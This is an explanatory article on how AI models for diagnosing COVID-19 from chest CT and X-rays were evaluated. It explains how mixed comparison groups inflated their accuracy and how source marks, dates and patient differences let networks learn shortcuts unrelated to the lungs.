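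With only two labels, COVID-19 and not COVID-19, softmax reduces to a single score, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the difference between the two sums. Every other disease now has a correct answer, "not COVID-19", so the forced choice does less harm in principle. But the network learns what "not COVID-19" looks like from the comparison scans that researchers gave it. *Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis* (Ebong, Büttner and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case, another group's network that had trained only on X-rays of COVID-19 patients and healthy people. When that group tested it on patients with other pneumonias, it classified half as COVID-19 and half as healthy, so it was wrong about all of them. The split looks random, although it could also reflect how visible the opacities were.

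### COVNet's results on its own test scans

COVNet did well when tested on diseases it had trained on. In a test set of 434 scans, it flagged 114 of the 127 COVID-19 scans (90%) and left 294 of the 307 others unflagged (96%). Across all three labels, it named the right one for about 390 scans, or 90%.

The 13 false alarms for COVID-19 could have come from the 175 CAP scans or the 132 non-pneumonia scans. In the worst case, all 13 were CAP scans, and the specificity against other pneumonias was 162 of 175, or 93%. That is still far above the 45% to 67% that Elmokadem and colleagues measured for experienced radiologists.

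The scan dates may be part of the explanation. The collection spans August 2016 to February 2020, but all the COVID-19 scans date from 31 December 2019 to 17 February 2020, so every earlier scan is a comparison scan. Hospitals replace scanners and change settings over several years, and a network could use image differences that reflect a scan's date to predict its label. The test could not reveal whether the network did this, because the researchers drew the training and test scans at random from the same collection.

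Ridley quotes a warning from COVNet's developers that the CT findings of all viral pneumonias overlap with those of other chest diseases. They took this overlap as a reason to combine several kinds of evidence before treating a patient, and they didn't claim that COVNet could replace other tests.

### Harder comparisons with other pneumonias

Harmon, Sanford and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT*, trained a two-label network on a more varied collection of scans, from 1,280 patients in several countries. They tested it on 1,337 other patients, 326 of whom had COVID-19. Its sensitivity was 84% and its specificity 93%.

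Most of the comparison patients were easy to distinguish from patients with COVID-19. Of the 1,011, 500 had CTs for various reasons at a hospital in Syracuse, New York, 271 came from a public collection of lung-nodule scans, and 100 were men with prostate cancer and unremarkable lungs. Only 140 had another pneumonia confirmed by laboratory tests. The network flagged 10% of these as COVID-19, compared with between 3.8% and 5.5% in the groups scanned for cancer.

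Among the pneumonias with a single reported type of cause, the network flagged 7 of 51 bacterial cases, 3 of 18 fungal cases and 3 of 61 viral cases. The 5% rate for viral cases is surprising because radiologists have the most trouble with viral pneumonia. Chance may partly explain it, since there were so few patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 14% for the viral cases and from about 7% to 26% for the bacterial ones.

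Another possible explanation is where the scans came from. All 140 pneumonia patients came from Syracuse. The network had trained on 356 other scans from that hospital, all labeled "not COVID-19", while all but one of the COVID-19 patients came from China, Italy or Japan. A network that had only learned some trait of Syracuse scans would do very well at labeling viral pneumonia there "not COVID-19". Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their positive and negative cases came from separate populations.

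As precautions, the researchers cropped the scans to the lungs, partly because some patients in Hubei had lain in isolation bags visible around the body, and randomly altered the brightness, contrast and noise of the training images. They also retrained the network without any scans from Tokyo. It then found COVID-19 in 87 of 109 Tokyo patients (80%), which is good evidence that it can detect the illness in a hospital that supplied no training data. But Tokyo supplied no comparison patients, so the test can't be used to estimate how many false alarms to expect in a new place.

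The network did worst at a second hospital in Milan, where it and a variant correctly classified 53% to 60% of 15 COVID-19 patients. Ten of the 15 had advanced consolidation in both lungs. The poor result fits how COVID-19 changes over time, from ground glass to a denser pattern that more diseases share, but 15 patients are too few to measure the effect.

After testing unaided radiologists, as described in the previous section, Bai's group compared a network with radiologists in *AI Augmentation of Radiologist Performance in Distinguishing COVID-19 from Pneumonia* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The study included 521 patients with COVID-19 and 665 with other pneumonias. The network scored each abnormal slice, and a second, small network combined the slices into one answer per patient. Six radiologists with 10 to 20 years' experience read the 119 test scans, first alone and then, at least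 a day later, with the network's prediction.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Radiologists alone (average) | 79% | 88% | 85% |
| Radiologists with the network's prediction (average) | 88% | 91% | 90% |

The radiologists improved significantly (in the statistical sense) with the network's help, although some of the improvement could come from reading the same scans twice. They still scored below the network's 96%, so they must have overruled it in some cases where it was right.

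Whether they were wise to do so depends on what the 96% represents. The comparison patients dated from 2017 to 2019 and came mostly from the United States, while the COVID-19 patients dated from 2020 and came mostly from China. The comparison patients were also older, averaging 62 years against 48, and 51% had a raised white cell count, against 2% of the COVID-19 patients. The raised counts suggest that many had bacterial infections, which are the easier ones to tell from COVID-19. For patients without an organism test, the researchers had searched old CT reports for the word "pneumonia" and kept cases that a second radiologist also found convincing, which favours scans with a textbook appearance.

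When Bai and colleagues tested the network on scans from separate hospitals, its accuracy fell from 96% to 87% and its specificity from 96% to 86%, so false alarms rose from about 4 to 14 per 100 comparison patients. This test had the same problem too, since its COVID-19 patients came from a hospital in Hunan and its comparison patients from Pennsylvania. The radiologists did not read these scans, so nobody knows whether their accuracy would also have fallen.

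### Swab-confirmed viral pneumonia

Including bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs in a test set raises a classifier's accuracy without testing it on the hardest cases, which are other viral pneumonias. *Diagnostic Performance in Differentiating COVID-19 from Other Viral Pneumonias on CT Imaging* (Rizzetto, Berta and colleagues, 2022) excluded both. The study used scans from 1,031 patients at one Milan hospital, all with a positive swab, 647 for SARS-CoV-2 and 384 for other respiratory viruses. It left out patients who also had evidence of a bacterial infection. Software computed a set of measurements from each scan, a method called radiomics, and a small network combined them to classify the scan.

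Three experienced radiologists and one trainee read the 220 test scans without other information. They used CO-RADS, a five-point scale for how strongly a CT suggests COVID-19, on which 3 means equivocal. The researchers first counted every 3 as COVID-19, to imitate a pandemic, and then as not COVID-19, to imitate a period with fewer cases.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
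| Readers, equivocal counted as COVID-19 | 83% | 66% | 78% |
| Readers, equivocal counted as other | 68% | 88% | 74% |
| Classifier | 79% | 78% | 79% |

The classifier performed only about as well as the readers. Its accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 151 of the 220 patients had COVID-19, so diagnosing COVID-19 in every patient would have been right 69% of the time. Rizzetto and colleagues point out that many earlier studies, with accuracies from 80% to over 95%, had included bacterial infections, whose distinct features make the task easier.

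The classifier's strongest result was on the 43 scans that at least two readers had marked equivocal. It classified 74% of these correctly, while the readers got 55% or 45% right, depending on how the researchers counted the equivocal ratings. But the researchers had picked these scans because the readers were unsure about them, and almost any other method would look better by comparison on such scans. Labeling all 43 as COVID-19 would have been correct for 26 (60%), which is within the classifier's confidence interval of 59% to 86%. A fairer test would also use the scans on which the classifier was least certain and check how the readers did on those.

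*CT radiomics facilitates more accurate diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* also compared COVID-19 with other viral pneumonias and found a larger advantage. A model that combined clinical information with measurements from the scan had an AUC of 0.93, against 0.69 and 0.82 for two trained radiologists who used CO-RADS. Only the difference from the first radiologist was statistically significant. Clinical information alone gave an AUC of 0.75, so the scan added information. But the test group was small, and the interval around 0.93 runs from 0.85 to 1.

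Rizzetto and colleagues used scans from a single hospital, which removes differences between countries but not between years. Their COVID-19 scans dated from March 2020 to April 2021, and their scans of other viral pneumonias from January 2015 to October 2019.

### A prototype that flagged healthy lungs

Ebong and colleagues tested a Siemens software prototype on 144 patients at a hospital in Ulm, Germany: 52 with COVID-19, 24 with bacterial pneumonia, 25 with fungal pneumonia and 43 without pneumonia. The software gives a COVID-19 score and measures how much of the lung is opaque. The researchers set the score threshold at 63% because it worked best on these same patients, which may overstate the software's accuracy.

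At that threshold the software correctly identified 42 of the 52 COVID-19 patients (81% sensitivity) but wrongly flagged 46 of the other 92 (50% specificity). A radiologist with three years' experience in chest imaging also identified 42 but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 4 of the 92.

The software raised 46 false alarms. It cleared only 16 of the 43 people without pneumonia (37%), so it must have cleared 30 of the 49 with bacterial or fungal pneumonia (61%). Ebong and colleagues partly blame overlap between diseases and also argue that the software had not learned what other pneumonias look like, but neither explanation seems to account for its worse results in people without pneumonia. They also found that it often mistook poorly ventilated areas for ground glass.

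In this hospital, the amount of visible disease explains little of the COVID-19 score. The software found opacity in an average of 0.05% of the lung volume of people without pneumonia, yet gave them an average score of 0.66. COVID-19 patients averaged 26% opacity and a score of 0.80. Patients with bacterial pneumonia had opacity in about 13% of the lung but scored 0.33.

The radiologist did far better with the same scans, so this result doesn't prove that overlap makes the task impossible. But the radiologist was less good at naming causes in general, and identified only 8 of the 25 fungal pneumonias.

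### Radiation injury and a commercial COVID-19 tool

Radiation pneumonitis is a cleaner test of a disease outside the list because it is not an infection. Giordano, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Radiation-Induced Pneumonitis in the Era of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, ran a commercial program, InferRead CT Lung (COVID-19), on scans from a university hospital in Rome. Infervision had trained the program first on patients from Wuhan and later on a larger population. It estimates the risk of COVID-19 for each scan. After a trial on its first 100 patients with an RT-PCR test, the hospital set 30% as the threshold between low and high risk.

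The study included 34 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia, 36 lung-cancer patients with radiation pneumonitis, and 30 patients who had symptoms but a clear CT.

| | "No COVID-19" | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 pneumonia (34) | 1 | 7 | 26 |
| Radiation pneumonitis (36) | 1 | 24 | 11 |
| Symptoms but a clear CT (30) | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The tool separated scans with opacities from clear ones almost perfectly. It assigned no COVID-19 risk to any of the 30 patients with clear scans and some risk to 68 of the 70 with pneumonia or pneumonitis.

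The tool's ability to separate the two diseases depends on what counts as a positive result. If any risk counts, it flagged 33 of 34 COVID-19 patients and 35 of 36 radiation patients, a specificity of 3%. If only high risk counts, it flagged 26 of 34 COVID-19 patients (76%) and correctly left 25 of 36 radiation patients unflagged (69%). These counts are a safer guide than the paper's summary statistics. The paper gives the second specificity as 63%, which doesn't match its own counts. It also reports that the AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.84 once the researchers applied the 30% threshold, but an AUC summarizes all thresholds, so applying one can't raise it.

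Giordano and colleagues conclude that the tool can distinguish the two diseases because it placed most radiation patients in the low-risk group. The results give this some support, since the median estimated risk was 42% for COVID-19 patients and 27% for radiation patients, although the ranges overlap.

However, the difference may come from how much of the lung was affected. The tool measured opacities in a median of 3% of the lung in COVID-19 patients and 0.5% in radiation patients. The COVID-19 patients had come to the hospital with symptoms in March and April 2020, and many had a CT to assess how far the disease had spread. The radiation scans dated from 2015 to September 2019 and came from routine cancer follow-up, where doctors can find pneumonitis that causes few symptoms.

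The 11 radiation patients with a high-risk result all had severe pneumonitis, meaning grade 3 or above on the standard scale for side effects of cancer treatment. If the risk estimate partly reflects the extent of the damage, it will be most misleading in the sickest radiation patients, for whom the choice between treating infection and inflammation is most urgent. With 36 patients, the link to the extent of damage remains a suspicion, but researchers could check it by comparing patients with equal amounts of affected lung.

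Immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that make the immune system attack tumours more strongly, sometimes inflame the lungs. Mallio, Napolitano and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Algorithm Trained with COVID-19 Pneumonia*, reported that an algorithm trained on COVID-19 also identified this inflammation. Such a result can help a doctor find abnormal lung, but it is a false positive if read as a diagnosis of COVID-19.

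### Can a network detect differences that radiologists miss?

Radiologists' mistakes don't prove that the information is missing from the image. A CT scan records finer differences in density than a person can see on a screen, and software can measure texture across the whole lung and combine hundreds of clues too weak to help a reader. For example, the average share of ground glass differs too little between diseases to sort individual patients, but several such differences together might sort them. So the low specificity in Elmokadem's study shows how those readers performed, and the best possible program could do better.

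The radiomics studies, COVNet, and the network of Bai and colleagues all appear to support this idea. But in each, at least some of the comparison scans are older than every COVID-19 scan or come from elsewhere, which gives a program clues unrelated to the disease. A program that used these clues would also outperform radiologists, who ignore most of them, so higher accuracy than a human reader is expected under either explanation.

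A study could enroll everyone who arrives with suspected pneumonia at several hospitals during the same months. This would help show whether a program's advantage over radiologists comes from differences in the source of the scans. All patients would have the same organism tests and be scanned on the same scanners, and each hospital would contribute patients with COVID-19 and patients with other diseases. The program's values and threshold would have to be fixed beforehand, and radiologists would read the same scans with the same additional information. If the program still beat the radiologists within individual hospitals, differences in source could hardly explain its advantage.

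Researchers used old scans because nobody had COVID-19 in 2017, so the label "not COVID-19" is certain for a scan from that year. Patients scanned during the epidemic may have the disease despite a negative swab, and a network that correctly flags them will appear to be wrong. *Quantitative CT imaging features for COVID-19 evaluation* compared COVID-19 patients with patients from the same period whom doctors had strongly suspected of having the disease but who turned out not to have it. Repeated swabs reduce the risk of mislabelling patients, but they cause delay and exclude patients who go home early.

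Collecting the two sets of X-rays closer together in time reduces confounding but may not remove it. *Diagnosis of Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pneumonia by Using Chest Radiography* tested a network called CV19-Net against three thoracic radiologists. Its X-rays of other pneumonias dated from October to December 2019, and its COVID-19 X-rays from February to May 2020. Hospitals replace few machines in half a year, but the pandemic changed how they took X-rays, for instance by moving more of the work to the bedside. Images taken only months apart can therefore still differ for reasons other than the disease.

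A direct test of look-alikes would also need enough patients with each disease, including diseases the program never trained on, and those patients would have to be at similar stages, with similar amounts of affected lung. None of the studies above comes close to meeting these requirements. Harmon and colleagues had 18 fungal cases, and Giordano and colleagues had only one look-alike disease, with 36 patients.

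### Why the accuracies don't form a ranking

It is tempting to line up these programs by accuracy and conclude that the network of Bai and colleagues, at 96%, is far better than the classifier of Rizzetto and colleagues, at 79%. The two numbers answer different questions. Accuracy depends on how many patients in the test have the disease:

accuracy = sensitivity × share with the disease + specificity × share without it

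For Harmon and colleagues, this gives an accuracy of 0.84 × 0.24 + 0.93 × 0.76, or 91%. More than three quarters of that comes from clearing patients without COVID-19, most of whom had no confirmed pneumonia. A program that never flagged anyone would have scored 76% on the same test. The last column of the table lists this baseline, the accuracy of giving every patient the more common answer.

| Program | Comparison patients or scans in the test | Accuracy for COVID-19 | Baseline |
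|---|---|---|---|
| COVNet | 175 CAP, 132 without pneumonia | 94% | 71% |
| Harmon and colleagues | 140 confirmed pneumonias, 871 others | 91% | 76% |
| Bai and colleagues, first test | Other pneumonias, mostly from the US | 96% | about 56% |
| Rizzetto and colleagues | 69 other viral infections | 79% | 69% |
| Prototype in Ebong and colleagues | 49 bacterial or fungal pneumonias, 43 without pneumonia | 61% | 64% |
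| Commercial tool in Giordano and colleagues, high risk only | 36 radiation injuries | 73% | 51% |

The prototype was less accurate than a rule declaring all 144 patients free of COVID-19 would have been. It may still be useful, because that rule would miss every case, but accuracy means little without knowing the mix of patients.

Sensitivity and specificity, taken separately, do not depend on how common the disease is in the test set, but they do depend on which patients are in each group. Specificity is an average over the comparison patients, whom the researchers choose. Harmon and colleagues reported a specificity of 93%. The same network would have scored 90% if they had tested specificity only on their 140 confirmed pneumonias, and about 95% if they had used only scans for cancer staging. The AUC has the same weakness, since it compares positive cases with whatever negative cases the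 study contains.

Studies also set their thresholds differently, so two equally good programs can have different sensitivity and specificity. The readers' figures in Rizzetto and colleagues' study also changed when the researchers reclassified the equivocal scans.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems because the program and the readers assess the same patients. They still need care if one side has more information, as in the radiomics study whose model used clinical data, or if the collection contains clues to the images' source that only a program would pick up. Results also differ between studies. The program was clearly better than the readers in the study by Bai and colleagues, about equal to them in Milan and much worse in Ulm. Of the three, only the Ulm study tested software that its researchers had not developed.

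## How training data let a model recognise the source instead of the disease

In several of the studies above, the COVID-19 scans and the comparison scans came from different countries or different years. The country or year is therefore a confounder, meaning that it helps predict the label but isn't part of the disease. A confounder becomes a shortcut when a model uses it to predict the label. Whether this happens depends largely on how well the confounder separates the labels compared with how well the signs of disease in the lungs do.

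### How a marker can outweigh the lungs

Suppose each image offers two clues. One is a lung sign, L, such as haze near the outer edge of the lung. The other is a source mark, S, such as the style of the letter that radiographers place in the picture to show left or right. Suppose also that the clues are independent given the disease: among sick patients, the lung sign is equally common on images with and without the mark, and the same is true among well patients. ("Well" here means anyone without the disease in question, including people with a different pneumonia.) For an image with both clues, Bayes' rule then gives

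log odds of disease = log[P(sick)/P(well)] + log[P(L|sick)/P(L|well)] + log[P(S|sick)/P(S|well)]

The first term is the prior log odds, which depends only on how many sick and well patients the data contain. P(L|sick) is the share of sick patients whose images show the lung sign, and the other shares are defined the same way. Each clue, whether a lung sign or a letter in the corner of the image, adds its own term, calculated in the same way. The term is large when the clue is much more common in one group than in the other.

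The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher collects equal numbers of COVID-19 images and other images, so the prior term is zero.

| Clue | COVID-19 images | Other images | Ratio | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sign | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.10 |
| Marker style | 95% | 5% | 19 | 2.94 |

The marker gets more than twice the weight of the lung sign. A missing clue adds a negative term, −0.69 for the lung sign (40% against 80%) and −2.94 for the marker (5% against 95%). Adding the terms gives a score for each kind of image.

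| Lung sign | Marker style | Log odds | Score for COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 4.04 | 0.98 |
| Absent | Present | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| Present | Absent | −1.85 | 0.14 |
| Absent | Absent | −3.64 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies an image as COVID-19 exactly when it has the marker, whether or not it shows the lung sign.

Training pushes a network toward weights similar to those in this formula by lowering the same penalty used to train COVNet. In the invented data, a network that always answered 0.5 would have an average penalty of 0.69. Using the lung sign alone would lower it to 0.61, using the marker alone to 0.20, and using both to 0.18. A network that relies on the marker therefore gains very little by also learning the lung sign. A real network may favour the marker even more, because a bright letter of fixed shape is easier to learn than a faint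 opacity.

The network has 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity and an AUC of 0.97 when the researcher tests it on held-out images from the same collection.

Suppose a new hospital installs the network and uses the same marker style on every image. The marker is equally common among its sick and well patients, so the true ratio is 1 and the third term should be zero. If half the patients have COVID-19, the correct scores are 0.75 with the lung sign and 0.33 without it. The network still adds 2.94 for the marker and returns 0.98 and 0.90 instead. It flags every patient, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%. In a hospital that never uses this marker style, the same network would classify every patient as negative.

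The AUC in either hospital is 0.70, because images with the lung sign still score higher than images without it. The hospital could recover a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% by choosing a new threshold, but the network learned nothing about the lungs beyond that sign.

### Pneumonia models in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed the same effect with real X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 images from three American sources, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' reports, and software extracted them for the two larger collections. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana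 images.

The researchers trained networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia on images kept out of training.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

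The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's images were tested separately. The pooled AUC could be higher because most positive images came from Mount Sinai and most negative ones from NIH. By ranking Mount Sinai images above NIH images, the network could correctly order roughly three quarters of the positive-negative pairs that the AUC counts. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the picture and ranked each image by its hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

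In the pooled data, the hospital helps predict the label because images from Mount Sinai were much more likely to be labelled as pneumonia. But it doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which patients have pneumonia, because every patient there comes from the same hospital.

The researchers also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The metal tokens that mark left and right were a strong clue, but the network didn't depend on them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

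The researchers tested whether pneumonia models use this by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
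| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better on new images from the same two hospitals as their pneumonia rates became more unequal. On images from Indiana it did no better, and apparently worse. This is strong evidence for the shortcut because the researchers changed nothing else on purpose. The drop in Indiana is less certain than the gain at the two hospitals, since only 39 Indiana images had the pneumonia label and the confidence interval for each AUC there extends about 0.09 on either side.

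Some of the study's results favour the models. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, within a wide margin of error. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, so pooling the data did not visibly reduce performance there. However, its AUC of 0.931 on data from the two training hospitals greatly overstated its ability.

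Some of the difference in pneumonia rates came from labelling. The Mount Sinai software counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist named pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the others used. Many Mount Sinai patients were also too ill to leave the ward for their X-ray, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients.

A model can still learn to recognise the source of an image when all the data come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished bedside X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognising the manufacturer could help a model predict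 it.

### One source for each label

In early 2020, few hospitals had COVID-19 images to share, so many researchers took their positive images from a new public collection and their negative ones from an older collection. The source mark then appears on every COVID-19 image and on none of the others, which makes the ratio in the formula infinite, along with its logarithm. A network can classify every training image correctly from the source mark without using the lungs. Collecting more images from the same two sources doesn't fix this.

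*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) lists several studies in which each label came from its own collection of images. One combined 50 COVID-19 images from a public repository with 50 healthy images from Kaggle, a website for sharing data, and reported an accuracy of 98%. Maguolo and Nanni covered the centre of each image in four such collections with a black square that hid most of the lungs. A network could still tell the collections apart, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.999 for each pair. An accuracy of 98% is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything about COVID-19 if each label came from its own collection.

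The COVID-19 repository was the hardest of the four to recognise, probably because doctors from many countries had uploaded its images and they had no common style. With the largest square, the network identified 88 of the 144 images.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a network on COVID-19 images from Hannover in Germany and older pneumonia images from NIH, all cropped to the lungs. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from the same two sources but 0.38 on images from other sources.

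An AUC below 0.5 means that the other pneumonias usually scored higher for COVID-19 than the COVID-19 images did. A network that had failed to learn the disease would have an AUC of about 0.5. A lower figure suggests that it had learned something else, which was more common among the other pneumonias in the new collections. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* reports that an audit by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also found that COVID-19 models relied on confounders.

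### Where the confounders come from

Some confounders come from equipment and software. Scanner manufacturers use different detectors and sharpening methods, and each hospital chooses its own settings. The owners of an image collection often shrink and compress the images and adjust their contrast before publishing it. Maguolo and Nanni noticed, for example, that the images in CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford, have unusually strong contrast. Differences like these remain after a researcher crops out the text at the edges.

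The date of an image can also reveal its label, as it could have in COVNet's data. Ben Ahmed and colleagues say that a radiologist, too, would find it easier to sort the images by year than by what the lungs show.

The direction of the X-ray beam, or projection, depends on how ill the patient is. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam enters through the back. For a patient in bed, staff slide the detector behind the patient's back and the beam enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If the COVID-19 images come from hospital wards and the comparison images from outpatient clinics, the projection predicts the label.

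Very ill patients have bedside X-rays in almost every hospital, so this shortcut can also work in a new one. A network that uses it may pass an external test and still be of little use to a doctor, who already knows that the patient is in bed. Zech and colleagues give a similar example from pneumothorax. Doctors treat it with a tube that drains the trapped air from the chest, and the tube appears in many images labelled pneumothorax. A network that has learned to find tubes may miss untreated patients.

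Perhaps the most obvious error of 2020 was comparing children with adults. Many researchers took their pneumonia and healthy images from the Kaggle collection, which comes from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, points out that that collection's patients were between one and five years old. Nearly all COVID-19 images showed adults, so a network could separate the labels by the size and shape of the ribcage and still score well on held-out images from the same sources.

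Sex can become a confounder in the same way when researchers merge collections, since 66% of the patients in one set may be men and 47% in another. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), Mottez, Fay and colleagues predicted patients' sex, age and race from the internal features of a network trained to find diseases on X-rays. The AUC was 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age above or below 70, and 0.77 for race, which radiologists can't identify from an X-ray. The features therefore contain this information, though the network may not use it to predict disease.

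Researchers also copied COVID-19 images from journal articles. Doctors tend to publish severe or unusual cases, so these images make the disease look more distinctive than it is. Journal production also often reduces the images' size and quality. If the comparison images come straight from a hospital archive, signs of compression can predict COVID-19.

Merged collections can contain duplicates. If the same image is in both the training set and the test set, the network can score well by remembering it, and the score is then weak evidence of how it would do on new patients. Several X-rays of one patient can have a similar effect if they are split between the two sets. Duplicates are hard to avoid in public collections because people combine them and republish the result under a new name. In one case the compilers merged several collections without realising that one already contained another.

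### The review of 2020's models

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) examined how common these problems were. The researchers searched for papers and preprints, uploaded between 1 January and 3 October 2020, that described machine-learning models for diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays or CT scans, or for predicting its course. They found 2,212 and kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts. They then excluded papers that described their methods too vaguely to reproduce, which left 61 in the preprint of the review and 62 in the final version, published in 2021. In both versions, they concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

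The table gives the main flaws as the preprint counted them.

| Flaw | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| High risk of bias in at least one of four areas (patients, image features, reference test, analysis) | 54 of 61 |
| High risk of bias in the choice of patients | 45 of 61 |
| Tests only on images from the sources used in training | 47 of 61 |
| Children aged one to five as the comparison group | 16 of 61 |
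| No check of how robust the model was (deep-learning papers) | 30 of 37 |
| No report of patients' age, sex and similar facts for each part of the data (deep-learning papers) | 26 of 37 |

Only 13 papers reported an external test, and one of those mistakenly used a collection that already contained both of the model's training sets. In the final version of the review, only 6 of the 62 papers had a low risk of bias in how they chose patients, according to HealthExec's *Growing library of literature on COVID-focused AI found wanting for usefulness*.

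The reviewers judged what the papers had demonstrated and did not show that every model would fail. A model with no external test might work well elsewhere, but nobody can know that from the paper. The documentation filter also removed several papers that the reviewers considered good, including some from leading journals such as *Radiology* and *Cell*. So "none of 62" applies to the best-documented papers, not necessarily the best models.

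The public collections were part of the problem. Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020), in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, warned that hundreds of models had appeared, most of them trained on public data with properties that could bias the models. In a later review, the group found that only 9 of more than a hundred collections were documented well enough to assess the risk of bias. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* reports that the collections used in more than two hundred published articles were not among the nine.

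### Large public collections in 2025

Much larger and more carefully prepared collections also have recognisable styles. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) drew 100,000 images each from four of the most popular collections: NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from Spain. They converted the images to the same format and size, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the upper corners, where text usually appears. A ResNet50 network still identified the collection for about 99% of the test images, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

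The network still reached 99% when Dack and Dai kept only the heart, the lungs and the vessels around them, and 94% when they shrank the cropped images to 32 pixels on each side, far too coarse to show most details of disease. It reached 89% with only the outlines of the organs, and 63% when they shuffled all the pixels, which leaves only the mix of light and dark. The collections evidently differ in brightness and texture throughout the lungs, so cropping can't remove the difference.

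Rafferty and Rajan (2025, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*) studied the same four collections but used only X-rays of patients facing the detector, so projection could not reveal the source. Their network also identified the source almost perfectly. They then trained seven types of network on each collection to detect five abnormalities, including pneumonia, or none. They set the thresholds on images from the training collection and tested the networks on the other three collections.

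Some results resemble the invented example of the hospital that uses one marker on every image. A ResNet50 trained on the NIH images had an average sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 76% on new NIH images. On the Boston images, its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 0.1%, so it flagged nearly every patient for every finding. Its AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.66, but it still ranked patients better than chance.

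The cause can't be exactly the same as in the invented example, because a network trained on one collection can't use the collection as a shortcut, since every image comes from it. The network may have learned shortcuts within the collection, such as signs of a particular ward's scanner. The Boston images may also have been brighter or darker than any it had seen, or the patients more seriously ill. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that a threshold chosen at one hospital can be useless at another.

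Rafferty and Rajan also found that many labels were wrong. Two radiologists checked 20 images labelled as pneumonia from each of two collections. The radiologists agreed with 9 and 8 of the 20 labels in the Boston collection, and with 7 and 3 of the 20 in CheXpert. Software had assigned the labels by searching radiologists' reports, and it often misread statements that a disease was absent. In one case, it recorded pneumonia when the radiologist had reported no consolidation to suggest it. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the rejection in 64 of them. The samples are small, and pneumonia is hard to see on a single X-ray. But the software's errors follow patterns that depend on how each hospital writes its reports, so a source mark can predict a faulty label better than the lungs can.

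### What data collection can fix

The most reliable remedy is to make each source equally common in both diagnostic groups. If every hospital contributes patients with COVID-19 and patients with other pneumonias in the same proportions, P(S|sick) equals P(S|well) for any mark of the hospital. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so giving the mark weight does not improve the model's fit to the training data. Zech and colleagues built a balanced training set with this property, and the model trained on it had nearly the same AUC in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

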